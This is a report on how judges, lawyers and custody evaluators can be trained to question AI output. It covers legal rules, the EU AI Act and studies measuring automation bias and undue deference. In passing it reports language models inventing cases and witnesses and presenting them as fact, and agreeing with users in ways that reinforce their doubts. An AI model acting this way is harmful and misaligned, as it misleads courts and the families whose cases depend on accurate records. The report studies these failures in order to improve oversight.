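# Training judges, lawyers and custody evaluators to question AI outputs

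## Where AI output enters custody and other legal decisions

Child custody is the legal responsibility for a child's care. When separated parents cannot agree on it, a court decides where the child lives, how much time each parent gets, and who makes major decisions about schooling and health. Some writers prefer newer terms such as "parenting plan". The American Psychological Association's *Guidelines for Child Custody Evaluations in Family Law Proceedings* (2023) keep "custody" because most legal authorities still use it.

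The professionals who prepare and make custody and other legal decisions now work with artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes without having chosen to. In this report, AI output means anything an AI tool gives a legal professional: a summary, draft, citation, recommendation or score. Whoever adopts it is responsible for it. Lisa Harker directs the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body for the family courts of England and Wales. Her *Improving children's lives* (2026) reports that court documents there already often contain AI-generated text, because social workers use transcription tools, lawyers search for case law with AI, and people without lawyers draft their submissions with ChatGPT.

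### The three roles and the best interests standard

The judge hears the evidence, finds the facts and makes the order. A parent's lawyer, if there is one, advises the parent, researches the law, drafts the court papers and argues the case. In harder cases the judge appoints a custody evaluator, a mental health professional who investigates the family and reports to the court on parenting arrangements. Mondaq's *What to Know About Forensic Evaluations in Child Custody Matters* lists the usual reasons for an evaluation in New York, including allegations of domestic violence, substance abuse, a mental illness that affects parenting, and a parent's move out of state with the child.

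Custody evaluations took about 21 hours on average, according to a survey cited in an older article, *Purpose and Utility of Child Custody Evaluations*. The evaluator interviews the parties, gives psychological tests, observes the family, reads records and speaks to collateral contacts (teachers, doctors and others who know the family), then writes a report and may testify on it. In England and Wales, officers of the Children and Family Court Advisory and Support Service (Cafcass) do comparable work.

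The best interests standard requires custody decisions to serve the child's welfare, judged on several factors. English lawyers call this the welfare principle. The factors vary by jurisdiction but commonly include the child's physical and emotional needs, each parent's ability to meet them, the child's existing ties, any history of abuse and, depending on age, the child's own wishes. The judge weighs these factors for one family without a formula, and a detail as small as why a father missed three weekend visits can shift the balance. A summary that records the missed visits but omits the reason may mislead the court even if every sentence in it is accurate.

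### Generated text and risk scores

Saied-Tessier's *AI in the Family Justice System* distinguishes generative AI, which creates new text, audio, video or code, from machine learning tools that find patterns in past data and predict events. The generative AI output that legal professionals see is mostly text, and the machine learning output is mostly risk scores.

Generated text comes from a large language model, the kind of system used in ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers add further training to make the answers more accurate, and many current products can also search the web. But the model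 still favours plausible text, and an invented case name can be as plausible in a legal argument as a real one.

A hallucination is invented content that an AI presents as fact, such as a case that does not exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges, includes an example from one judge. A law clerk had finished a memo and, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the example does not establish an error rate for any product.

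General hallucination rates are hard to find and go out of date quickly. The Nuffield Family Justice Observatory published a briefing on AI in March 2026. According to the briefing, as reported in Social Work Today's *Could AI improve the experiences for those in the family justice system?* (2026), hallucinations occur in 3% to 30% of outputs, depending on the model. Saied-Tessier's article on the briefing's 2024 edition gives the same range, but bases it on tests that the *New York Times* reported in November 2023, so the range is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

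Retrieval-augmented generation is a common way to reduce the problem. The tool first searches a document collection, such as a publisher's database of judgments or the papers in a single case. It then gives the language model the question and the passages it found, and the model generates an answer from them, often with links that the reader can open. Jaitley and colleagues note that legal publishers' tools have access to cases and can use techniques that make fake citations less likely. Other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a case decided, are harder to remove. The search can also miss a crucial passage, and the answer will still read smoothly.

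A risk score is a number or category that a statistical tool assigns to a person or family to predict an outcome. Analysts build the tool from past cases with known outcomes. For example, they might use records of families reported to a child protection agency that show whether a child entered care within two years. They fit a model that predicts the outcome from recorded details, such as earlier reports or a parent's arrests. In the simplest designs, each detail has a weight. The tool adds up the weights for a new family, converts the total into a probability, and may label the result "low", "medium" or "high".

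If the tool's probabilities are well calibrated, a score of 0.20 means that about 20 in 100 families with that score went on to have the outcome. A judge cannot tell from the score whether this family is one of the 20. The score also cannot reflect facts that nobody recorded, which matters a good deal in custody cases involving coercive control, a pattern of domination in a relationship that may leave no record of physical violence.

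Most evidence on such tools comes from child protection and domestic abuse work, and little comes from custody cases. According to Social Work Today, the Nuffield briefing cites a 2020 study by What Works for Children's Social Care, in which machine-learning models built on English local authority data performed poorly by the researchers' own measures of success. The briefing also cites studies in which machine learning improved the assessment of domestic abuse risk, and systems that overestimated risk for particular demographic groups. Harker gives the usual explanation for these overestimates, that a model trained on past decisions reproduces their bias.

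A reader can check a generated sentence against the document or judgment it describes. Because a score has no source text to compare it with, the reader has to ask what data the tool used, which outcome it predicts, and how often it has been wrong about similar families.

### One contested case, from filing to order

In this invented case, a mother asks the court to let her two children live mainly with her and move with her to another state. She alleges that the father controlled her money and her phone for years. He denies it and opposes the move. Only the mother has a lawyer.

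**Filing.** The mother's lawyer asks an AI research tool for the law on relocation, then pastes her meeting notes into a chatbot and asks it to draft an affidavit, the written statement that the mother will swear is true. The research may include a case that does not exist. The draft may change "he usually kept my bank card" to "he always kept my bank card", and the father can then attack the mother's credibility over a word she never used. *AI for family law* (Jhean, 2026) cites a survey by the software company 8am, which found that among family law professionals who use AI, 41% use it to summarise case files, 36% to do substantive legal research and 34% to produce first drafts.

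The father turns to a free chatbot for his reply. Four in five private family law cases in England and Wales involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Harker, and more than 80% of Coloradans who enter the family law system are unrepresented, according to Colorado Lawyer (2024). Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?* describes a 2025 Court of Appeal case, *D (A Child) (Recusal)*, in which a mother relied on an AI-generated written argument that mixed real authorities with citations to nonexistent cases and misapplied the law. Lord Justice Baker called such reliance on AI "entirely understandable". The opposing lawyer and the judge still have to check such a document, even if neither has ever used a chatbot.

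During a custody evaluation, the evaluator records her interviews, and a transcription tool turns the audio into text and a summary. Such tools can make mistakes with accents, tone and non-standard speech, as Social Work Today reports from the Nuffield briefing. If the mother says "he didn't let me work" and the transcript reads "he did let me work", the file contains evidence against her, and only the recording can show what she said. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants the family justice system to agree standards that address the need to preserve audio, according to Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*.

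The evaluator's file may also hold social workers' notes that began as AI transcripts. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 British councils and found that their views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight.

The evaluator then asks a language model to tidy her report and suggest recommendations. This already happens in the neighbouring field of school psychology. *AI in psychoeducational assessment* (Farmer, 2025) surveyed 100 school psychologists who use AI at work. Of the 45 who used it for reports, 69% had it rewrite sections for clarity and 67% had it generate recommendations. None had it produce a whole report. In a custody case, the recommendations address the judge's question most directly, so using AI to draft them can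 affect the outcome more than using it elsewhere in the report.

A judge in a custody case may face several hundred pages, and a clerk may ask an AI tool for a chronology and, after the hearing, a draft order. The chronology can easily leave out small acts of control over money and phones, because none of them looks important alone. AI tools can also invent details. In a second-hand account, one judge told Jaitley et al. that a colleague's AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that in October 2025 two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained factual errors, including misidentified people and misquoted state law. Both judges said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review.

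A family judge in England used AI for a safer task, simplifying a judgment that he or she had already written. The judge used the judiciary's secure version of Copilot to produce versions for parents with learning difficulties. The Transparency Project, which explains family court decisions to the public, quotes a passage from the judgment saying that all the advocates found these versions "immensely useful". The judge knew the original thoroughly and could check each version against it, which isn't possible for a judge who reads an AI chronology before reading the file.

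An early error, such as a wrong line in a transcript, can also pass into the evaluator's report, then the chronology, and finally the order. It looks better supported each time another document repeats it.

Some AI tools reach families directly. According to Social Work Today, the Nuffield briefing covers virtual assistants, plain-language versions of legal documents and online platforms that propose settlements based on past cases. The virtual agent on Cafcass's website was answering around 2,500 queries a month in December 2024. According to GovNet's *AI for Good*, Cafcass advisers also use an AI tool to draft letters to children, adjusted for reading age and interests, and must review each letter before it is sent.

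### When the reader defers to the machine

At each of these stages, a person is supposed to read the AI output before it affects the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Undue deference, which researchers call over-reliance, is accepting a wrong AI output on a point one would have judged correctly alone, as when an evaluator remembers what the mother said but leaves the faulty transcript uncorrected. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct AI output and keeping one's own mistake. For example, a judge might dismiss a correct date in the chronology because software produced it, and keep a wrong one from memory.

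Official guidance in England and Wales treats human oversight as the main safeguard when AI is used in the justice system. In *Artificial intelligence and justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant mapped 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or in development in the justice system. She found no evaluation of a UK deployment that had examined whether this oversight works.

### How common use is, and who gets training

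For a Northwestern University study in December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges, drawn from 1,738, and 112 replied (22.3%). Just over 60% of the respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common task, at 30%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft court documents such as orders, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions.

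In a later question, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had earlier reported using a tool at least rarely. The share of respondents who use AI is therefore somewhere between a half and three-fifths, depending on what a judge counts as use. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to answer. The survey's larger limitation for custody is that it included no state judges, and state courts hear most American custody cases.

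Family lawyers report heavier use. Jhean reports that in 8am's survey of 177 family law professionals, 69% personally used general-purpose AI and 55% used AI tools daily or several times a week. Only 25% of firms had adopted AI built for legal work. 8am sells such software, which is a reason to treat its figures as rough.

We found no survey of custody evaluators, so the nearest substitute is surveys of psychologists in general. In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025), 56.9% of 528 respondents had used AI for work in the previous six months. In an American Psychological Association survey, the share of psychologists who had never used AI at work fell from 71% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*. Most of these psychologists treat patients and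 do not write for a court, so custody evaluators may well use AI differently.

Nearly all psychologists who use AI say they check its output. In the National Register survey, 96.6% of users reviewed or edited the output before official use, and Farmer found a figure of 94% among school psychologists who used AI for reports. Both figures are self-reported, and a psychologist who softens the tone of a paragraph counts the same as one who finds a false statement in it.

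Training lags behind use in all three professions. Among the federal judges, 45.5% said that court administration had offered them no AI training, and 15.7% were not sure. About three in four of those who recalled an offer had attended, or roughly 29% of all who answered. In the 8am survey, 64% of family law firms provided no AI training and had no plans to, while 8% made it mandatory for all staff. Of the psychologists, 81.6% wanted the National Register to provide AI training. Courses for custody work are starting to appear. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) has scheduled one for evaluators, judges and lawyers at its November 2026 symposium. The Northwestern researchers did not ask what the judges' training had covered, so an hour on data protection counts the same as an afternoon of checking citations, and the attendance figures are little guide to skill.

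## What the rules require each profession to know

Judges, lawyers and psychologists were responsible for their work long before AI, and the newer texts mostly extend that responsibility to AI output. These texts are clearer about who is responsible for a mistake than about how people should learn to find mistakes.

### Judges

In England and Wales, the main text is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). It covers judicial office holders, including family judges, and their clerks, legal advisers and support staff, but does not list Cafcass officers.

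Judges should have a basic understanding of what an AI tool can do and where it fails before they use it. The guidance warns that a public chatbot does not take its answers from an authoritative database, and that its answers about the law often rely heavily on American and historical material. Judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world.

Judges must check the accuracy of AI output before relying on it and must always read the underlying documents. They are personally responsible for material issued in their name, and they should discuss with their clerks and assistants how those staff use AI.

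The guidance advises against using AI to find law that the judge cannot verify independently. It accepts AI as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT this way in 2023, when he became the first British judge known to have written part of a judgment with it. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him explaining that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one.

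The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task, as long as the judge takes care that the summary is accurate. A judge who asks for a chronology of an unread custody file would have to read the underlying documents to check it, which uses up much of the time the summary was meant to save. The guidance doesn't specify whether to read the file before or after the summary. A judge who starts with the summary may read the file with the summary's emphasis in mind and miss the same small acts of control that the tool left out.

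The guidance's section on bias covers errors and prejudices that a model picks up from its training data. The guidance does not mention automation bias. It describes writing that seems highly persuasive but contains obvious errors, but only as a sign that somebody has used AI to prepare a document for the court.

Pakistan's Supreme Court has more directly addressed how readers treat AI outputs. In a judgment on a rent dispute, Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah listed automation bias among the dangers of AI in court and recommended that judges "trust but verify". Abbasi writes in *Pakistan's top court urges AI guidelines to improve judicial efficiency* that around 1,500 district judges there had reportedly used Judge-GPT, a tool adapted to local law. The court expected them to verify every reference. The judgment mostly calls for rules rather than setting them, and recommends that two national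 bodies write a framework for AI in the courts.

On 9 October 2026 Birss issued a second English text, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It guides the senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI, and it covers training. Its central rule, quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026), is that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work". Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled.

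The last condition protects confidential papers, but a tool that meets it cannot look up whether a case exists unless it connects to a legal database. Without that connection, the judge has to check elsewhere.

The courts had already run pilots on summaries, transcripts and chronologies, among other tasks, to test how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. A family judge would want to know both before relying on a chronology, but Rose's account gives no figures for either.

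English judges have a strict duty to verify AI output, but the 2025 guidance does not require them to be trained in how to do it. Birss encouraged all judges to read the guidance and "apply it with care", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that, under the Position Statement, the Judicial College, which trains judges, will continue to provide in-person and online sessions, guidance and recorded materials. The article mentions no duty to attend.

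### Lawyers

American lawyers owe a duty of competence under Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers in states that adopt them. Under Comment 8 to the rule, lawyers should keep up with changes in legal practice, including the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and complete the continuing education their state requires. The association added the phrase on technology in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT was released.

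The association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the rule to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limits of the specific tool they use, but they need not become experts. How much checking the output needs depends on the tool and the task. In the relocation case, the mother's lawyer would need to check a list of authorities for the judge more thoroughly than a list of questions for her next client meeting.

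Opinion 512 also says that lawyers who supervise others should see that their colleagues and staff are trained in the AI tools relevant to their work and in the risks of using them. This is close to a duty to provide targeted training, meaning instruction in a specific tool and its use in one's own tasks, rather than a general course on technology. The opinion is advisory and doesn't prescribe a syllabus or a test. Still, 8am found that most family law firms provided no AI training, which seems inconsistent with the opinion, at least for firms whose lawyers already use AI.

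In England and Wales, a lawyer who relies on a wrong AI output may also face a negligence claim. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms. Its examples of misuse, as reported in Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026), include adopting an untested tool without due diligence, failing to explain to a client how the AI works, and missing errors or bias in the output.

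The same statement warns that lawyers can also be liable for failing to use AI if a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism would have used it in the same situation. The taskforce's example is a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts who fails to advise a client that an AI tool could review a large volume of documents. It is unclear whether a court would apply this to a family solicitor with a few hundred pages of messages between two parents, because that depends on what other family solicitors do. But as AI becomes more common, lawyers will find it harder to escape the duty to check AI output by not using AI.

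The taskforce's statement is not legislation, although judges have adopted its earlier statements on other technologies. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed more formal rules in its 2026 final report, which made 15 recommendations on the use of AI to prepare court documents. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, the council wants regulation to start with lawyers and their professional regulators, with a practice direction from the courts to consolidate the rules on accuracy and verification. The council rejected a general duty to declare the use of AI.

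Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) says that the regulators would remain responsible for guidance on appropriate use of AI, accompanied by continuing training. The law firm's account does not describe a compulsory course.

The council would be stricter about witness statements, requiring witnesses of fact to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their evidence. The mother in the relocation case could not truthfully make the proposed declaration about the affidavit a chatbot drafted for her, even if her lawyer later changed "always" back to "usually". But the recommendation is for civil proceedings, and family courts have their own procedure rules.

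### Custody evaluators

The American Psychological Association's custody guidelines are aspirational, so a psychologist who departs from them has not necessarily broken a rule. The association can enforce its Ethics Code against members, and many state licensing boards also apply it. Evaluators from other professions, such as social work, follow those professions' codes.

Under Standard 2.01 of the Ethics Code (2017 edition), psychologists must undertake relevant education, training, supervised experience, consultation or study before they provide services involving technologies that are new to them. This applies to an evaluator who has never used a language model and wants one to suggest recommendations for her report. However, the standard lists these as alternatives, so private reading may be enough, and nobody has to test whether she can find a false statement in a draft.

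Standard 9.09 covers automated services that score and interpret psychological tests. It requires psychologists to choose a service based on evidence that it is valid, and they remain responsible for how they apply and interpret the results. The standard fits a program that scores a personality questionnaire, but it fits a chatbot less well when an evaluator pastes in her interview notes and asks what they suggest about the father. The notes are not a test, and the chatbot may have no validity studies for that use. An evaluator who followed the spirit of the standard would look for evidence that the chatbot is valid for that task and would not rely on its answer if she found none.

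In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council has recommended that expert witnesses in civil cases declare their use of AI. This would help the other side question the expert, but would not show that the expert knew how to check the output.

The table sets out the duties by profession and place.

| Profession | Text | Required competence | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, England and Wales | AI guidance and Position Statement of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Basic understanding of a tool before use; verification of every output; reading the underlying documents | The Judicial College offers it; the guidance does not mention it |
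| Lawyers, United States | Model Rule 1.1 and Formal Opinion 512 | Reasonable understanding of the specific tool; checking suited to the task | Supervisors should see that lawyers and staff have it |
| Lawyers, England and Wales | Existing professional duties, with a practice direction proposed | Accuracy of everything they put before the court | Continuing training alongside regulators' guidance |
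| Custody evaluators who are psychologists, United States | Ethics Code, Standards 2.01 and 9.09 | Preparation before using a new technology; evidence of validity for automated test services | One of several permitted ways to prepare |

### AI literacy in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act applies to all three professions because its duties depend on what a person or organisation does with an AI system. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses one under its own authority. The definition of a deployer, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes individuals, companies and public authorities but excludes personal, non-professional use. A family court, a law firm and a self-employed custody evaluator can therefore all be deployers, but a father who uses a free chatbot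 to draft his own court papers probably isn't one.

Article 4 of the Act concerns AI literacy, the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) points out that the duty covers AI systems of every risk class. It therefore extends to an ordinary drafting tool in a law office.

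Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Gültekin-Várkonyi, writing at that time, took this to mean that a court or law firm had to weigh the risks and benefits of its tools, assess what its staff could do and develop a curriculum for them.

The EU then softened the duty in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. Deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. According to a recital, a passage giving reasons for the law, stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data pointed to an extra burden, particularly on smaller enterprises. Many family law practices and most independent evaluators are small enough to benefit from the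 change.

The new duty is still compulsory. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it "a binding obligation of means" and describes it as a compromise between the Council, which had favoured a voluntary model, and the Parliament, which had wanted something more prescriptive. Under an obligation of means, a court must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. The amended article, as quoted by the blog 9am.works, states that deployers need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

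A law firm could therefore meet the duty and still employ a solicitor who cannot recognise an invented case. The Act does not require a certificate either. Before the amendment, *AI literacy*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advised organisations to record their measures and update them as the technology changed. Such a record would show that a firm had held a course, but not what its staff could do afterwards.

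The wording also fits judges and self-employed evaluators poorly. Judges are independent office holders and may not count as a court's "staff", although the reference to other people who use AI on the deployer's behalf probably covers them. A self-employed evaluator may work alone, in which case a duty to support other people's AI literacy does little to improve the evaluator's own.

### Human oversight and awareness of automation bias

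The Act sets further duties for high-risk systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems used by or on behalf of judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Gültekin-Várkonyi connects this to recital 61, which names bias, error and opacity as the dangers. The recital excludes purely administrative aids, such as tools that remove names from judgments, from the high-risk category.

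An AI system that proposes findings to a family judge on the mother's allegations would be high-risk. Her lawyer's research tool would probably not be, because a lawyer does not act on the court's behalf. A court-appointed evaluator's tool is harder to classify, since she works for the court but forms her own opinion. The classification also depends on what the provider intended the system to do, so a judge who uses a general chatbot may be relying on a product that the provider never designed to meet the high-risk rules.

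Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must deliver each system in a way that lets the people overseeing it "remain aware" of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

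Article 26(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a court with a high-risk system, this comes closer to compulsory training than anything in Article 4. The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a duty of awareness will work well. Their first concern is that the duty falls on the provider, who is the wrong party or at least only one of the right ones. The provider controls the system's design, but automation bias occurs among the people who use the system, and its causes include their motivation and the organisation they work in. For example, a software company that puts a warning beside an AI summary still can't give a family judge more time to read the file.

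Regulators would also have difficulty proving that a judge deferred too much to an AI recommendation, because they would need to know what an unbiased judge would have decided. For many decisions, nobody can establish that. In custody cases, for example, two careful judges may weigh the same facts differently under the best interests standard. An order that follows the AI's recommendation is therefore not in itself evidence of automation bias, since the judge may simply have agreed with it.

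The content of the duty is uncertain too. The Act reduces decades of psychological research on automation bias to a short definition. Researchers disagree or are unsure about what causes the bias in high-risk uses of AI, so it is hard for a provider to know what an overseer should be aware of.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, draw more on current research into automation bias and how people work with AI. Providers would then have more definite guidance than the word "aware", and regulators would have something to check. The standards would only be as good as the research behind them, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider more empirical work essential. They also ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, instead of requiring only that people know about it.

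Proof may also be less of a problem than it looks, because the provider's duty is to make awareness possible. A regulator can check this by examining the instructions and the screen a judge sees, without proving that any judge was biased in a particular case. But a provider might then satisfy the regulator with a warning that judges soon stop noticing.

Some parts of a custody decision do have a right answer. Anyone with the transcript can check whether a witness testified, even though no one can say for certain which parent the children should live with. A court could give its judges a summary that includes a witness who never appeared, and count how many of them notice. When the European Parliament considered the draft Act, it called more broadly for human oversight "based on appropriate training" to overcome automation bias, in a passage that Laux and Ruschemeier quote. The final recitals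 no longer contain that explanation.

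## How undue deference arises and how it is measured

Judges might miss an invented witness in a summary for different reasons. Some might have read the transcript and trusted the summary anyway, while others might have had no view of their own to compare with it. Only the first group would show undue deference, so counting the judges who missed the witness would not be enough to measure it.

Most evidence on undue deference comes from outside family law. The closest studies involve physicians, law students who reviewed debt cases, and criminal judges who saw risk scores.

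### Why people accept wrong output

Language models tend to write in the same fluent, assured style whether they are right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes "expert mimicry", in which a model produces the citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing that readers associate with expertise. Readers can then mistake polish for reliability. Polish is often a sign of reliability in human writing, since a lawyer who writes a clear and confident memo on relocation has usually read the cases, but a model can write an equally confident memo about a rule that no longer applies.

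*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three general AI tools with 60 cases on Indian contract law, where the rules on when a court makes a party perform a contract had recently changed. The rate of high-confidence errors, meaning wrong answers given with a high confidence rating, was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied the old rules, but its average confidence score was 9.1 out of 10, so a lawyer who used that score to decide which answers to check would have had little warning of the errors.

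Models also tend to agree with their users. An evaluator who doubts the mother's account may ask a chatbot whether the interview notes support that doubt and receive a fluent answer that they do. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such agreement can reinforce the user's existing beliefs and discourage critical evaluation.

A citation gives an answer a different kind of authority, because it suggests that anyone could check the claim. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which citations raised people's trust in AI answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The participants were not experts, and they reported trust rather than making decisions, so the finding may not apply to a judge. But it suggests that some readers trust an answer more because it has a citation,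 without considering what the citation says.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more time and attention than they have. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that court research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in debt claims. A family judge with a long file to read before a hearing is in a similar position.

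Correcting an AI output often takes more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In custody work, an evaluator may be able to approve an AI transcript with one click, but correcting it means finding the recording, listening to the passage and typing what the mother said.

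Even subject experts may correct an AI's errors less than they should. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as either human or AI-generated. They then measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating. When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. The student work was identical, so the label caused the difference. It is unknown whether custody evaluators would treat a harsh AI assessment of a parent the same way.

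Following a score may also protect a judge from blame. A judge who departs from a "low risk" label and turns out to be wrong has to explain why she ignored the tool, whereas a judge who followed the label can point to it. Formal rules don't provide this protection, since English judges are personally responsible for what they issue, but colleagues and the press may still judge the two mistakes differently. The studies discussed here did not test the effect of this incentive, though the *International AI Safety Report* notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

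Taking the work seriously doesn't necessarily prevent deference. Scientific American describes an experiment with simulated drone strikes, in which participants saw images of civilians, including children. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, said the participants "were really trying", and that in real life they would have killed many innocent people.

### Two rates that separate good reliance from bad

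Undue deference is a behavior, so surveys of trust in AI measure it poorly. A judge can distrust AI in general and still adopt a wrong date from an AI-generated chronology because she is in a hurry. Surveys that ask psychologists whether they review AI output before using it also measure deference poorly. A better test records a person's own answer, shows them the AI's answer, and then records their final decision.

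Chanda and colleagues use two rates from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

- **Self-reliance** is the share of cases, among those where the person was right and the AI wrong, in which the person stays right.
- **AI reliance** is the share of cases, among those where the person was wrong and the AI right, in which the person adopts the correction.

Both rates should be as close to 100% as possible. Low self-reliance indicates undue deference, and low AI reliance indicates under-reliance.

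In an invented example, evaluators make 200 decisions, each about a different family. Each decision answers a question with a known right answer, such as whether the file records a police visit. The evaluators first decide alone and get 140 right, or 70%. Then they see the AI's answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator right alone (140) | 120: all stay right | 20: 13 stay right, 7 become wrong |
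| Evaluator wrong alone (60) | 45: 29 become right, 16 stay wrong | 15: all stay wrong |

Self-reliance is 13 out of 20 (65%), and AI reliance is 29 out of 45 (about 64%). The evaluators lose 7 correct decisions and gain 29, so they finish with 140 − 7 + 29 = 162 correct, and accuracy rises from 70% to 81%.

Accuracy improves on average, so a court that looked only at accuracy would call this a success. But seven families who would have had a correct decision without the AI now have a wrong one, and the 29 corrections help other families.

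Accuracy also doesn't distinguish careful reliance from blind copying. The AI alone is right on 165 of the 200 decisions (120 + 45), or 82.5%. An evaluator who copied every AI answer would therefore be slightly more accurate than the evaluators in the example, but would have a self-reliance of zero, because copying would replace all 20 correct decisions on which the AI was wrong. If both rates were 100%, the evaluators would get 185 right, or 92.5%.

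With a worse tool, the same habits can lower accuracy. Suppose the AI is wrong on 60 of the 140 decisions that the evaluators got right, and right on only 30 of the 60 they got wrong. If both rates stay the same, the evaluators lose 21 correct decisions and gain about 19, so their accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. A court therefore can't assume that people who did well with one product will do well with the next.

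The two rates can be calculated only when the right answer is known, so they can't be applied to the final custody decision. Self-reliance is also measured on only 20 of the 200 decisions here, so researchers studying an accurate tool need many decisions or have to plant errors. Asking people to commit to an answer first may make them more reluctant to change it than they would be in ordinary work.

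Omissions are even harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between acting on a system's incorrect advice and overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. If an AI-generated chronology leaves out the father's control of the mother's bank card, a judge who has not read the file may overlook it. Neither rate would record this error, because she had no earlier answer to keep or abandon.

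### Physicians with cited answers

Chanda and colleagues measured the two rates in 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented generation tool that in this study retrieved text from clinical guidelines and a textbook.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. This produced 736 decisions, each with the physician's answer recorded before and after they saw CORA's.

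The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. AI reliance was 64.3% and self-reliance was 64.6%. The physicians were far from deferring blindly, but they gave up about one in three right answers when CORA contradicted them.

Both rates differed sharply depending on whether the physician thought the citations supported CORA's answer.

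| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

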